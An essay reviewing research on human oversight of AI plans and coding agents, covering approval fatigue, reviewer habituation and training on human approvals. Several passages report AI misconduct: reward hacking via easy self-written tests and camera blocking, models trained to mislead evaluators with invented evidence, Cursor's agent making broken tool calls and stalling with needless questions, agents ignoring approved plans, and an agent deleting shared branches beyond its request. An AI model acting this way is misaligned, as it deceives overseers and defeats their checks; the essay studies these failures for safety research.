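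*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024) found that explanations resembling those of dermatologists increase dermatologists' confidence and their trust in the system. Greater trust is neither good nor bad in itself, since it could reflect better understanding or just a more persuasive display.

### Explaining a plan

Unlike a diagnosis, which is a single answer, a plan can fail at any of its steps. Chen, Yang and colleagues (*Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, 2025) studied plans for a robot moving balls between rooms. Thirty people judged plans from a language model, half of which were wrong, and from a conventional planning program that was always right. They judged two plans from each version of the planner.

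People judged an average of 1.52 of the language model's two plans correctly without an explanation and 1.76 with one. The explanations seem useful because they helped people tell good plans from bad while hardly changing their trust in the planner.

However, the explanation told people whether the plan was correct and, if not, what had gone wrong, such as a ball left in the wrong room. Participants read this before accepting or rejecting the plan, whereas those judging unexplained plans decided before learning whether the plan worked. Anyone who believed the explanations would have scored 2 out of 2, so the more surprising result is that people still got about one plan in eight wrong. The experiment shows that a reliable verdict helps people judge a plan, but not whether explaining the planner's reasons would help them reach that verdict themselves.

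Chen and colleagues also let people choose a step from which the language model would rewrite its plan. Trust rose slightly and the accuracy of people's judgements fell slightly, to 1.38 out of 2. Neither change was statistically significant, but the researchers suggest that people may have assumed a revised plan must be better, though half of the revised plans in this experiment were still wrong.

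### When the method has no familiar counterpart

An AI system that uses an unfamiliar method may have no reasons its overseer would recognise. Some doctors, for example, found the AI Clinician's explanations of its sepsis doses implausible. A more familiar account, such as "this patient's blood vessels are too relaxed", might have persuaded them, but nothing in the system's calculation corresponds to it.

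An accurate translation of a method into familiar terms may therefore look wrong to an expert, and a more convincing one may not describe how the system made the plan. GPT-4V's reasons for the skin diagnoses are an extreme case, because it had no access to the classifier's calculation and could only suggest why someone might have given the photograph that label. Spitzer and colleagues note that even a model's explanation of its own decision can be unfaithful, and so of little help in verifying the model's reasoning.

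An inaccurate account of the method can still contain a true fact about the case. If the explanation mentions an irregular border, a doctor can check for one, and it is some evidence of melanoma however the classifier reached its answer. The greater danger is that the doctor will misjudge when the system is likely to fail. Suppose the classifier had learned to associate melanoma with rulers, because doctors tend to measure the moles that worry them. A doctor who believed the explanation about borders would expect errors on moles with misleading borders, but not on harmless moles photographed beside a ruler.

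Developers can test an explanation by changing the feature it mentions. If covering the ruler changes the diagnosis and smoothing the border does not, an explanation that cites the border is false. Most overseers cannot run such tests while a patient is waiting, so they depend on someone having run them beforehand.

Another option is to leave the method unexplained and show overseers something about the plan that they can judge directly. People could check a highlighted route through a maze without knowing how the AI found it. Grandmasters could judge AlphaZero's moves by how the game continued, and air traffic controllers could judge the advice in MAHALO by the distance it aimed to keep between aircraft.

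This approach works only if someone can examine the plan's consequences or properties before approving it. A doctor can check the planned dose to each organ in a radiotherapy plan, but a sepsis dose has few such properties to check. The doctor can learn from an explanation that the system chose the sepsis dose to improve long-term survival, but still can't check whether it will.

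## Approving the plans and actions of AI agents

People who oversee coding agents could check whether an unfamiliar plan is sound more easily than most overseers can, such as a doctor, who cannot give the same patient two different doses to see which works better. A software developer can copy a project and let the agent try its plan on the copy. In practice, people overseeing coding agents usually decide whether to approve a plan before the agent has run anything, and they may have to make dozens of these decisions during a single task.

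### What a developer approves

Suppose a developer asks an agent to add a trash folder to a bookmark manager, so that users can recover deleted bookmarks. Many coding agents have a "plan mode", in which the agent reads the project's files without changing them and then writes a plan describing which files it would change and how. The developer can approve the plan or ask for changes.

Once the agent starts work, it may show permission prompts, each asking the developer to approve one action. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Anthropic's coding agent originally asked by default before running a command or changing a file. When the agent finishes, the developer sees the changed code, often with test results, and decides whether to add it to the project.

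A permission prompt can be hard to judge even when the command is familiar. In one case adapted from Anthropic's log of incidents, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work within a project). The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only those on their own machine. Any developer would recognise the command, but it might have done more than the user asked.

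Mitchell and colleagues point out that an agent's overseer is usually also its user. The person who judges whether a command is safe is therefore also waiting for the work to finish, and each approval request delays it.

### Approval rates for prompts and plans

Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of permission prompts but reject 39 percent of plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). In an earlier article, the company put approval of prompts at 93 percent and blamed "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

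Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, so a careful overseer would also approve nearly all of them. If 5 of 1,000 prompts were dangerous, a developer who rejected exactly those five would approve 99.5 percent. A developer who rejected 30 at random would approve 97 percent and would miss all five dangerous prompts about 86 percent of the time.

The 97 percent figure also excludes actions that users approved in advance. By June 2026, about half of command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let it run certain commands without asking, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with approval prompts switched off. The Decoder, reporting on a study of Claude Code's use, says that new users let the agent run without individual approvals in about 20 percent of sessions and that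 people grant it more freedom as they gain experience.

It is unclear how these choices affect the approval rate. If the least cautious users have switched their prompts off, the people who still see them should be more careful than average. If users have mostly exempted routine commands, the remaining prompts should deserve more scrutiny. Either effect would tend to lower the approval rate, so 97 percent is somewhat more worrying than if everyone saw every prompt.

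### Why people reject more plans than prompts

A plan gives an overseer more to object to than a single action does. If a plan contained 16 independent decisions, and the overseer found each acceptable 97 percent of the time, all 16 would be acceptable only about 61 percent of the time. The overseer would then reject about 39 percent of plans without being any stricter about each decision. Real decisions are not independent and plans vary in length, but the example shows that a higher rejection rate for plans need not mean that overseers pay them more attention.

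Rejecting a plan may also mean something milder than rejecting a command. In *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) observed 16 developers using the ordinary plan modes of Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The developers sent back 21 of the agents' 39 plans with questions or requests, which would be a 54 percent rejection rate if every returned plan counted as a rejection, but all 16 sessions ended with an approved plan. Anthropic does not explain how it counts rejections.

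Developers see a plan before the work begins, when a sentence may be enough to change it, but prompts arrive during the work. Anthropic estimates that these prompts require developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. Developers who have already approved a plan may also feel that the individual steps are settled.

The tasks probably differ too. Practitioners whom Felder and colleagues interviewed often gave small changes straight to the agent but asked for plans when the work was large, unfamiliar or sensitive. Plans for such work may well contain more mistakes.

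Finally, developers often have a preferred way of doing the work. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. One said, "if there are multiple approaches, I tell what is the correct approach". This developer is asking for strategic conformance, and developers who want it can reject a sound plan because it uses a different method.

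Nobody has reported whether the plans that Claude Code's users rejected were worse than the ones they approved. The rejected 39 percent could be mostly faulty plans, or mostly sound plans that differed from what the developer had in mind. Rejection was less common among engineers using HULA, another coding system that Felder and colleagues discuss. They approved 82 percent of the plans it successfully generated.

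Researchers could settle the question by having agents carry out rejected plans in copies of the projects and testing the results. This would be fairly cheap. When Felder and colleagues had agents carry out the plans that developers approved in ordinary plan mode, the average plan cost $3.29 and took 15 minutes. They did not have agents carry out the versions that developers had sent back.

### What 1,053 testers did with a dangerous command

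Anthropic also reported an experiment on permission prompts. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers for what they thought was a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the researchers were interested in their approvals. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

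Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after a tester had seen 50 or more prompts.

The 13.6 percent is H, the share of faulty proposals rejected. Sensitivity (d′) also depends on how often testers rejected harmless commands, which Anthropic did not report. If testers rejected 3 percent of harmless commands, the overall rejection rate among Claude Code's users, their d′ would be about 0.8 and their criterion (c) about 1.5, similar to the hypothetical rubber-stamping overseer described earlier.

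The decline from 17 to 5 percent is what approval fatigue would produce, but it could have other causes. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start. Even if individual testers did become less likely to reject a dangerous command, the figures do not show whether they had stopped reading or noticed something odd and approved it anyway.

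The testers were not working on their own code, so they had little to lose from a destructive command. Doctors reviewing radiotherapy plans chose the machine's plan less often when a real patient would receive it, and developers might likewise be more careful with their own projects. But people working on something they care about may also be too absorbed in it to read a prompt closely. The rate in ordinary use could therefore be higher or lower than 13.6 percent.

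Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was arguing for replacing most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands. It has since made that check the default for many users. Still, the testers approved so many dangerous commands that developers working on their own code would approve more than half even if they caught them three times as often.

### When people could not tell good plans from bad ones

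An experiment on plans can measure both kinds of error if the researchers know which plans are faulty. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) studied how 248 people recruited online worked with an agent on six simulated everyday tasks. Three of the agent's plans were sound and three were flawed. Some participants could edit the plans and others could not. In each group, some could check and correct each action as the agent proposed it, while the rest let the agent run.

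All participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. The table gives the answers of the 127 who could not edit the plans and so judged them as the agent wrote them. The last column covers the 63 of these who also could not correct the agent's actions.

| Task | Plan | People who trusted it | Correct results when the agent ran alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanging currency | Flawed | 84% | 0% |
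| Paying a credit card bill | Flawed | 84% | 78% |
| Booking a television repair | Flawed | 94% | 44% |
| Setting alarms | Sound | 95% | 95% |
| Booking flights | Sound | 86% | 98% |
| Planning a trip to Japan | Sound | 81% | 6% |

On average, these people distrusted about 13 percent of the flawed plans and the same share of the sound ones, so their d′ was about zero. He and colleagues suggest that the plans were misleading because they looked plausible: they were clearly structured and covered most of what the task required.

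Some of the flaws were also hard to recognise without knowing how the agent worked. The agent's currency plan put two transactions in one step, but the agent could carry out only one action per step, so it missed one of them. The participants had learned this rule in a tutorial, but a person reading the plan as ordinary instructions would have seen nothing wrong.

The last column shows that the flawed plan for the credit card bill usually worked, so people who trusted it were mostly right about the outcome. The sound plan for the trip usually failed because the agent chose an itinerary that did not match the request. Judging the text of a plan is therefore only part of judging what the agent will do with it. The participants also could not reject a plan outright, and stating trust in a plan is not quite the same as approving it.

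Letting people edit the plans did not help much overall. The researchers rated each finished plan from 1 to 5. Edits raised the average rating of the currency plan from 2.0 to about 2.3, and roughly one in ten people who could edit it got a correct result, compared with none of the others. But edits lowered the ratings of all three sound plans, which had started at 5. One would expect these results if people could not tell which plans needed changing.

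Checking individual actions helped more in the Japan trip task, raising the share of correct results from about 5 to 22 percent. Across all six tasks, people who could edit plans and correct actions got 56 percent right, compared with 54 percent when the agent worked alone.

The agent in He and colleagues' study ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a 2023 model that was already old when the study appeared. Current models write much better plans, so flaws should be less common, but those that remain may be harder to see. The study cannot show whether people have become better or worse at finding them.

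### How developers rate and revise plans

Felder and colleagues used much newer models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They built Waypoint, a tool that lists a plan's assumptions, main decisions and tests separately and lets a developer comment on each part. In their study, 16 developers planned two features for a bookmark manager they had never worked on, one with Waypoint and one with an agent's ordinary plan mode.

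The review and revision stage took an average of 18.0 minutes with Waypoint and 8.2 without it, including the time the agent spent revising. Felder and colleagues sorted the developers' comments and requests by purpose:

| Purpose | Waypoint | Ordinary plan mode |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for tests or other evidence | 20 | 6 |
| Correcting what the software should do | 15 | 7 |
| Choosing how to build it | 6 | 7 |
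| Asking for clarification | 17 | 11 |
| Asking for more detail | 8 | 3 |
| Changing how the plan was presented | 7 | 12 |
| Directing the agent's way of working | 2 | 8 |
| Endorsing part of the plan | 8 | 0 |

Only 13 of the 137 comments and requests concerned how to build the feature. The developers mostly addressed what the software should do, how to test it and what the plan meant, which they could do without knowing the project well. This may be a sensible way to review an unfamiliar plan, but a faulty method could pass unquestioned. In 7 of the 32 sessions, the developer made no substantive comment or request.

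Developers rated Waypoint's plans as more complete and more satisfying, and were more willing to let the agent carry them out (an average of 3.88 out of 5, compared with 3.38). They did not rate the plans as significantly more correct. Their scores on a comprehension quiz did not differ significantly either, although a three-question quiz taken by 16 people could easily miss an improvement. The tool may have increased developers' confidence in the plans without much improving their understanding of them.

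The experiment cannot show whether it helped them catch bad plans, because none of the plans was clearly faulty. All 32 approved plans led to software that passed every test of the requested behaviour, as did 16 attempts in which the agent worked without a plan. The tests did not catch every problem, since one agent passed them after leaving out the planned changes to the web and mobile versions.

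The interviews that preceded the experiment suggest that such approvals happen. Five of ten practitioners told Felder and colleagues that they had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could undo the work or inspect it later. That can be reasonable, since a faulty plan does little harm if its effects can be reversed. One practitioner described a plan that depended on a network connection blocked by another team's rules. Those rules were in the other team's documentation, so a reviewer could not have seen the problem from the plan alone.

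### Whether the agent does what its plan says

Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers often assumed the agent would follow the plan. They put effort into the plan so that they could put less into checking the code. Most never looked at the agent's reasoning while it worked, and one said "I don't care what it does in between" the plan and the result.

Approving a plan saves time only if the agent follows it. An analysis of 16,991 agent runs, cited by Felder and colleagues, found that coding agents often departed from the plans they were given. It also found that good plans improved the agents' results, while poor plans led to worse results than having no plan.

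Felder and colleagues tracked whether agents followed 51 requests that developers had added to their approved plans. With the ordinary plan modes, agents followed 11 of 18. Most of the failures were missing tests or final checks, which a developer who looked only at the finished feature might never notice. With Waypoint, agents followed 31 of 33, but the requests in the two groups differed, so the higher rate may not be due entirely to Waypoint.

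An approved plan is therefore weak evidence of what the agent then does. A developer who reviews the plan carefully and then approves every prompt has checked the plan but not the agent's actions. Some interviewees took more care at the end, including one who read and approved every line of code for serious projects. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes.

### Approvals of agent-written code over time

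Reviewing the finished code is the last chance to catch a mistake, and reviewers may become less strict with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who reviewed AI agents' code in public projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site. It compared the earliest tenth of each person's reviews with the latest tenth, drawing on 11,429 reviews submitted over about seven months in 2025.

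| | Earliest tenth of reviews | Latest tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved the code | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

The remaining reviews contained comments but no verdict. Among reviews with a verdict, the share of approvals rose from 71 to 88 percent. Between the first and second halves of their reviews, 52 percent of reviewers became more approving and 28 percent became less so.

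Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that reviewers had become used to approving and were inspecting less. They found that reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to reduce their comments most. But reviewers normally have to explain what is wrong when they ask for changes and can approve without commenting, so more approvals would bring fewer comments even if reviewers read the code just as carefully.

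The agents' code may also have improved, since their developers updated the agents during the year. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality. They found that approvals correlated more closely with a reviewer's experience than with the date, but the two are hard to separate because they increase together and the typical reviewer contributed only 17 reviews.

Reviewers' approval of agents' code rose from 30.7 percent in January to 41.7 percent in July, while their approval of human-written code in the same projects fell from 37.8 percent in January to 29.1 percent in June. This rules out the explanation that reviewers were becoming more lenient about all code, but the same pattern would appear if the agents had improved and the human programmers had not.

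Reviewers can sensibly check less when faults become rarer. Their inspections could therefore have become less thorough even if their trust had grown for good reasons, contrary to what Yu and colleagues argue. To find out whether reviewers cut back too far, researchers would need to follow the approved code and count the faults that appeared later.

Reviewers' median response time also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. That includes time a change spent waiting for a reviewer, so the increase could reflect a growing backlog rather than slower reading.

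### Where unfamiliar methods enter

Coding agents often introduce methods their users do not know, because an agent can write in almost any programming language. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues about releasing a feature written in Go, a language the developer had not known a month before. The developer had reviewed every line and thought the code "looked legit".

A reviewer new to a programming language may read every line of an agent's code and still, in effect, rubber-stamp it, because they may not know what a mistake looks like. In Go, for example, many operations report a failure by returning an error value, and the program may carry on if the code ignores it. A developer used to languages in which such a failure normally stops the program could fail to notice that the error check is missing.

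An unusual tool or software library causes the same difficulty. Another developer said that when an agent used an unfamiliar library, "I usually will have to trust the model." The developer could read the library's documentation, but that takes time, and saving time was the reason for using the agent.

One interviewee gave the same request to two different agents and felt more confident when they agreed. If each agent were wrong 10 percent of the time and their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong only 1 percent of the time. But agents trained on similar material may make the same mistakes, which would make their agreement much weaker evidence that they are right.

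These developers accepted unfamiliar methods, whereas the air traffic controllers in MUFASA rejected a colleague's solution more often than their own. This difference fits the idea that people resist an unfamiliar plan when they have their own answer and accept it when they have none. However, the interviewees used agents frequently, and people who distrust unfamiliar code may be less likely to use them.

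An agent may also find a solution without showing how. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Developers who rarely read the reasoning might not notice it was missing until a step looked odd and they wanted to know whether the agent had a good reason for it.

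### An experiment on strangeness

None of these studies varied how strange a plan looked while keeping its quality the same. He and colleagues compared sound and flawed plans, Felder and colleagues compared two ways of presenting and reviewing plans, and Anthropic tested whether people would reject a dangerous command.

Such an experiment is possible because developers differ in what they find familiar. To build the trash folder, some would mark a deleted bookmark with a date and hide it, while others would move it to a separate table in the database. Researchers could first learn which method each developer uses by asking them to solve similar problems, as MUFASA did with controllers. They would then show everyone plans based on each method. The same plan would be familiar to some developers and unfamiliar to others, so its quality could not explain any difference in how the two groups judged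 it.

Each method would need a sound plan and a faulty one. The faulty version might forget to remove deleted bookmarks from search results, for example. The researchers would confirm which plans worked by having an agent carry them out in copies of the project, and would give all the plans the same length, label and amount of explanation. The results would distinguish three possible effects:

| Effect of an unfamiliar method | Faulty plans rejected | Sound plans rejected |
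|---|---|---|
| Developers become readier to reject | More | More |
| Developers become readier to approve | Fewer | Fewer |
| Developers find faults harder to recognise | Fewer | More |

The first two are shifts in the criterion, and the third is a loss of sensitivity. If 100 developers each judged eight plans, two of each kind, the researchers would have 200 judgements per kind, which should be enough to detect an effect as large as the 18-point difference in MUFASA.

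Both ways of building a trash folder are well known, so this design would test only mild unfamiliarity. A method that no developer uses would be unfamiliar to everyone, but the researchers would then need tests to show that the unfamiliar and ordinary plans were equally good. They could also ask half of the developers to sketch their own solution before seeing any plan. If having their own solution makes people resist, those developers should reject more of the unfamiliar plans, including the sound ones.

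## When approvals are used to train the model

A developer who rejects a sound but strange plan from a coding agent loses that one plan. If the company behind the agent also trains on the rejection, the agent becomes less likely to propose such plans to anyone. Training on the approval of a faulty plan can likewise make similar faulty plans more common.

Some companies already train models on their users' reactions. Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer* describes retraining the company's coding agent on real use, which can produce a new version in about five hours. According to *The Verification Horizon* (2026), companies more often extract feedback from usage logs and use it in a later round of training.

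### How ratings become rewards

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs or choose the better of two. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these judgements. The main model then produces many new outputs, and training makes the ones with high predicted ratings more likely.

When people choose between two outputs, A and B, the reward model usually gives each a score r and assumes that

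chance that people prefer A = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores one point more than B, people should prefer A about 73 percent of the time, and if it scores two points more, about 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores until they fit the choices people made. Random mistakes mostly cancel out over many ratings, but a bias that most raters share becomes part of the score. The reward model then applies that bias to plans that nobody has rated.

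Suppose a model can answer a request with any of three plans and at first proposes each a third of the time. A conventional plan is worth 6, and overseers rate it 6. An unfamiliar plan is worth 9, but they rate it 5 because it looks strange. A flawed plan is worth only 2, but it looks plausible and they rate it 7. Companies usually limit how far training can move a model from its original behaviour. In a simple version of such training, each plan's final share is proportional to

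original share × e^rating

The table shows the result with these invented ratings, and what would happen if overseers corrected one or both of their mistakes.

| Ratings used in training | Unfamiliar plan (worth 9) | Conventional plan (worth 6) | Flawed plan (worth 2) | Average worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 33% | 33% | 33% | 5.7 |
| Overseers' actual ratings | 9% | 24% | 67% | 3.6 |
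| Flawed plan's rating corrected to 2 | 27% | 72% | 1% | 6.7 |
| Unfamiliar plan's rating corrected to 9 | 84% | 4% | 11% | 8.1 |
| Both ratings corrected | 95% | 5% | Under 1% | 8.9 |

Training on the overseers' actual ratings raises the average rating from 6.0 to 6.6, while the plans' average worth falls from 5.7 to 3.6. A company that tracked only the ratings would think its model had improved. If overseers learn to spot the flawed plan but still dislike the unfamiliar one, the model mostly proposes the conventional plan, which is safe but gives up much of what the unfamiliar plan could add.

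Real ratings contain both kinds of leaning. Reviewers of research proposals gave the most novel ones lower scores, and people who rate text seem to do something similar. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites research that attributes the narrow range of trained models' writing partly to people's preference for familiar text. Some of that preference may be sound, since text generated to be improbable is often incoherent.

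People also reward agreement. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes an analysis in which raters tended to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, and training on such preferences sometimes made answers less truthful. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model excessively flattering.

The reward model can add its own errors. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested reward models on answers that differed in superficial features, and the models disagreed with the majority of human raters 39.4 percent of the time.

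### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment on how such training affects human judgement, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In the first of two tasks, a model read a long story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, with the story in front of them, had three minutes per question to decide which answer was correct. In the second task, a model wrote a short program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program on their own test cases.

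For the story questions, the researchers tried two reward models, a general one trained on people's preferences between chatbots and a specialised one trained on ratings of similar arguments. For the programs, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot study had typically tried two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

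Training raised evaluators' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the model was right. The last column of the table covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
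| Story questions, specialised reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With the specialised reward model, evaluators did worse than chance. They used the full three minutes on story questions and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model than on programs from before training, so they were not rubber-stamping. The outputs had become harder to judge. The trained model invented more believable evidence and contradicted itself less when defending a wrong answer. Its faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluators wrote, while faulty programs from before training usually failed the first test.

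When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the model for being right, it became more accurate, and its wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning in general.

Later work disputes how far the experiment's results apply to ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the model was given only the beginning of each story during training, which in about 87 percent of cases was too little to determine the answer. The reward model was given none of the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it.

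Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer language model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, and they found no sign of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward in a way its designers did not want. With the newer model but the shortened stories, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the reward hacking still disappeared. The original result therefore depended on details of the set-up. They did not repeat the human evaluations, and they did not retrain models on the programming task or with the specialised reward model.

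Wen's team defended the set-up in a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the forum version of the critique. They said that shortening inputs is common in practice, and that they had deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who lack time to check a long document.

The dispute leaves open the case that most resembles an unfamiliar plan, in which the model has all the information it needs but the judge cannot check the result. In the original experiment, neither the model nor the judge had all the information, and in the corrected one both did. When only the model has it, the model might still learn to persuade the judge rather than to be right, or it might learn to be right because correct answers are easier to defend.

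### MONA: rewarding what the overseer can foresee

When ratings are unreliable, one option is to carry out the plans and reward the results instead. But an agent may find a way to make the results look better than they are. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) proposed MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), a training method for cases where an agent prepares such a trick over several steps and the overseer does not notice.

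Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a step credit for everything that follows it:

value of step 1 = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r is the reward at each step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. MONA replaces the later rewards with the overseer's forecast:

value of step 1 = r₁ + approval₁

Training then works as follows:

1. The agent takes a step.
2. The overseer, or a model that stands in for the overseer, scores how useful the step seems for the rest of the task, without seeing what it leads to.
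3. Training makes the step more or less likely on the basis of that score and any immediate reward.
4. The agent takes its next step, which earns a separate score and does not change the reward for the previous one.

In one test environment, an agent built on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote the program. Another model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how well they covered the problem. The reward for the program depended on how many of the agent's own tests it passed. If the problem was to decide whether a triangle has two equal sides, the agent could write ten correct tests whose answer was always "true", and then a program that always answered "true".

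The score for the tests counted for a tenth as much as the score for the program. Suppose easy and thorough tests both get full marks, but the program would pass all of the easy tests and only 60 percent of the thorough ones. Ignoring the discount γ, the total reward in ordinary training is 1.1 with easy tests and 0.7 with thorough ones, so the agent learns to write easy tests. Under MONA, the reward for the first step, writing the tests, is 0.1 either way, so the agent gains nothing by making them easy.

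As expected, agents trained in the ordinary way earned high rewards but wrote programs that did badly on a separate set of good tests. Agents trained with MONA earned lower rewards but wrote better programs, although both kinds received the same feedback. The experiment was somewhat artificial, because the researchers had instructed the model to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

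In a simpler environment, an agent had to push one box into a hole but could cheat for extra reward by blocking a camera and pushing in a second. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the original data that agents cheated 91.5 percent of the time after ordinary training and never after MONA, which used an ideal overseer. When Heath replaced that overseer with a model that had learned to predict good and bad behaviour, the best agent still never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 percent of the time, compared with 99.9 percent under the ideal overseer. Heath's training runs were very short, and an agent that nearly always fails has little opportunity to cheat.

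The overseer's approval must not depend on the outcome. In another task, an agent summarised loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, although nationality would have helped predict the rewarded decision. When the researchers based approval on the decision a fixed model made after reading the summary, the agent learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone.

This restriction also makes MONA poor at discovering good unfamiliar plans. An overseer who doubts a strange plan could be persuaded by seeing it work, but MONA excludes that evidence because the agent might have manipulated it. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a move like AlphaGo's move 37 would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA, since people did not foresee its value. There is little reason to use MONA in Go, where the final score is reliable. It makes more sense when an agent can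 influence how people measure its success and a hidden exploit could do serious harm.

Under MONA, an agent can still propose plans the overseer could not have devised, because people can often recognise a good step they would not have thought of. The overseer could also ask a research team to assess a proposal, which would widen the range of plans that can earn approval. But MONA does not correct the ratings. If each plan in the invented example were a single step, the flawed plan would still win with its rating of 7. Farquhar and colleagues note that letting the agent argue for a step before the overseer scores it can make this kind of failure more likely, which fits the research on persuasive explanations.

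*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) advises against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, which it describes as having limited potential for harm. It also warns that a very capable agent could still exploit the approval it receives.

### Training for solutions that people can check

Another approach is to train the model to present its work so a less capable judge can check it. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this at OpenAI with school-level maths problems. They first trained a model only to get the right answer. It became more accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate as this training went on.

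The researchers then trained a large model, the prover, against a much smaller one, the verifier. The prover earned rewards for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its helpful role and wrong solutions in its sneaky role. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on solutions from all the rounds so far. The verifiers became harder to fool, and the helpful prover had to write solutions that the verifiers could distinguish from the sneaky ones.

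People also found the helpful solutions easier to judge as the rounds went on, although the training used no human ratings. By the end, these solutions were as easy to check as the original model's and more often correct. In a pilot study that the researchers describe as potentially flawed, the sneaky solutions became harder for people to catch.

The method depends on how much smaller the verifier is than the prover. It worked with verifiers between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's size. Training became unstable with a verifier ten times smaller than the low end of that range, and a verifier as large as the prover led to solutions that were accurate but hard for people to check. The method also requires problems with known answers, which rules out many of the plans that overseers find hardest to judge, such as dosing plans for sepsis.

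Training a model to write checkable solutions also made it less accurate, a loss of accuracy called the "legibility tax". In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) report that this model got 60 percent of answers correct, compared with 80 percent for the model trained only to be right. They tried to avoid the loss by dividing the work between two models. A solver learns to find the answer, and a translator learns to rewrite the solution in a checkable form without changing the answer.

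In Kim and Lee's experiment, the solver got 57.0 percent of problems right, and the translated solutions were right for 56.9 percent, so translation lost almost no accuracy. A single model trained roughly as Kirchner and colleagues had done reached only 22.3 percent, though Kim and Lee suggest this may be partly because it had no room to reason before writing its solution. The models were small and old, and Kim and Lee did not test whether people could judge the translated solutions more accurately.

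If the approach works for harder problems, it could suit unfamiliar methods better than MONA does. The solver can keep a method that no overseer would have recognised as promising, as long as the translator can find an argument for the result that an overseer can follow. The argument need not describe how the solver found the answer, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on how it was found. Many plans have no such proof, and translating them might only produce a more persuasive account.

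### Whether poor oversight reinforces itself

Mitchell and colleagues argue that weak oversight and training could make each other worse. A tired overseer approves plans quickly, and the company treats those approvals as evidence of success. Training then favours confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, which encourage people to check even less. This can happen without anyone intending it whenever a company rewards approvals that no longer reflect careful examination.

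They describe the loop as a potential one, and the evidence for its links is uneven:

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| People check less after many approvals | Suggestive: approvals rose with exposure among Anthropic's testers and GitHub reviewers, but nobody measured attention directly |
| Companies train on users' reactions | Direct: Cursor describes doing so |
| Training on flawed judgements makes errors harder to see | Disputed: Wen and colleagues found this, but their set-up may have caused it |
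| The retrained model makes people check even less | No direct measurement |

When Cursor trained its agent on real users, the agent learned to make broken tool calls to avoid negative rewards and to put off changes by asking unnecessary questions, according to daily.dev's *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a summary of the company's account. Both tricks exploited the way Cursor calculated rewards and didn't depend on a tired user approving bad work.

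The company also compared an updated agent with the previous version. The updated agent's changes stayed in users' code 2.28 percent more often, and users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied replies. These results could mean that the agent made better changes or that its mistakes were harder to notice.

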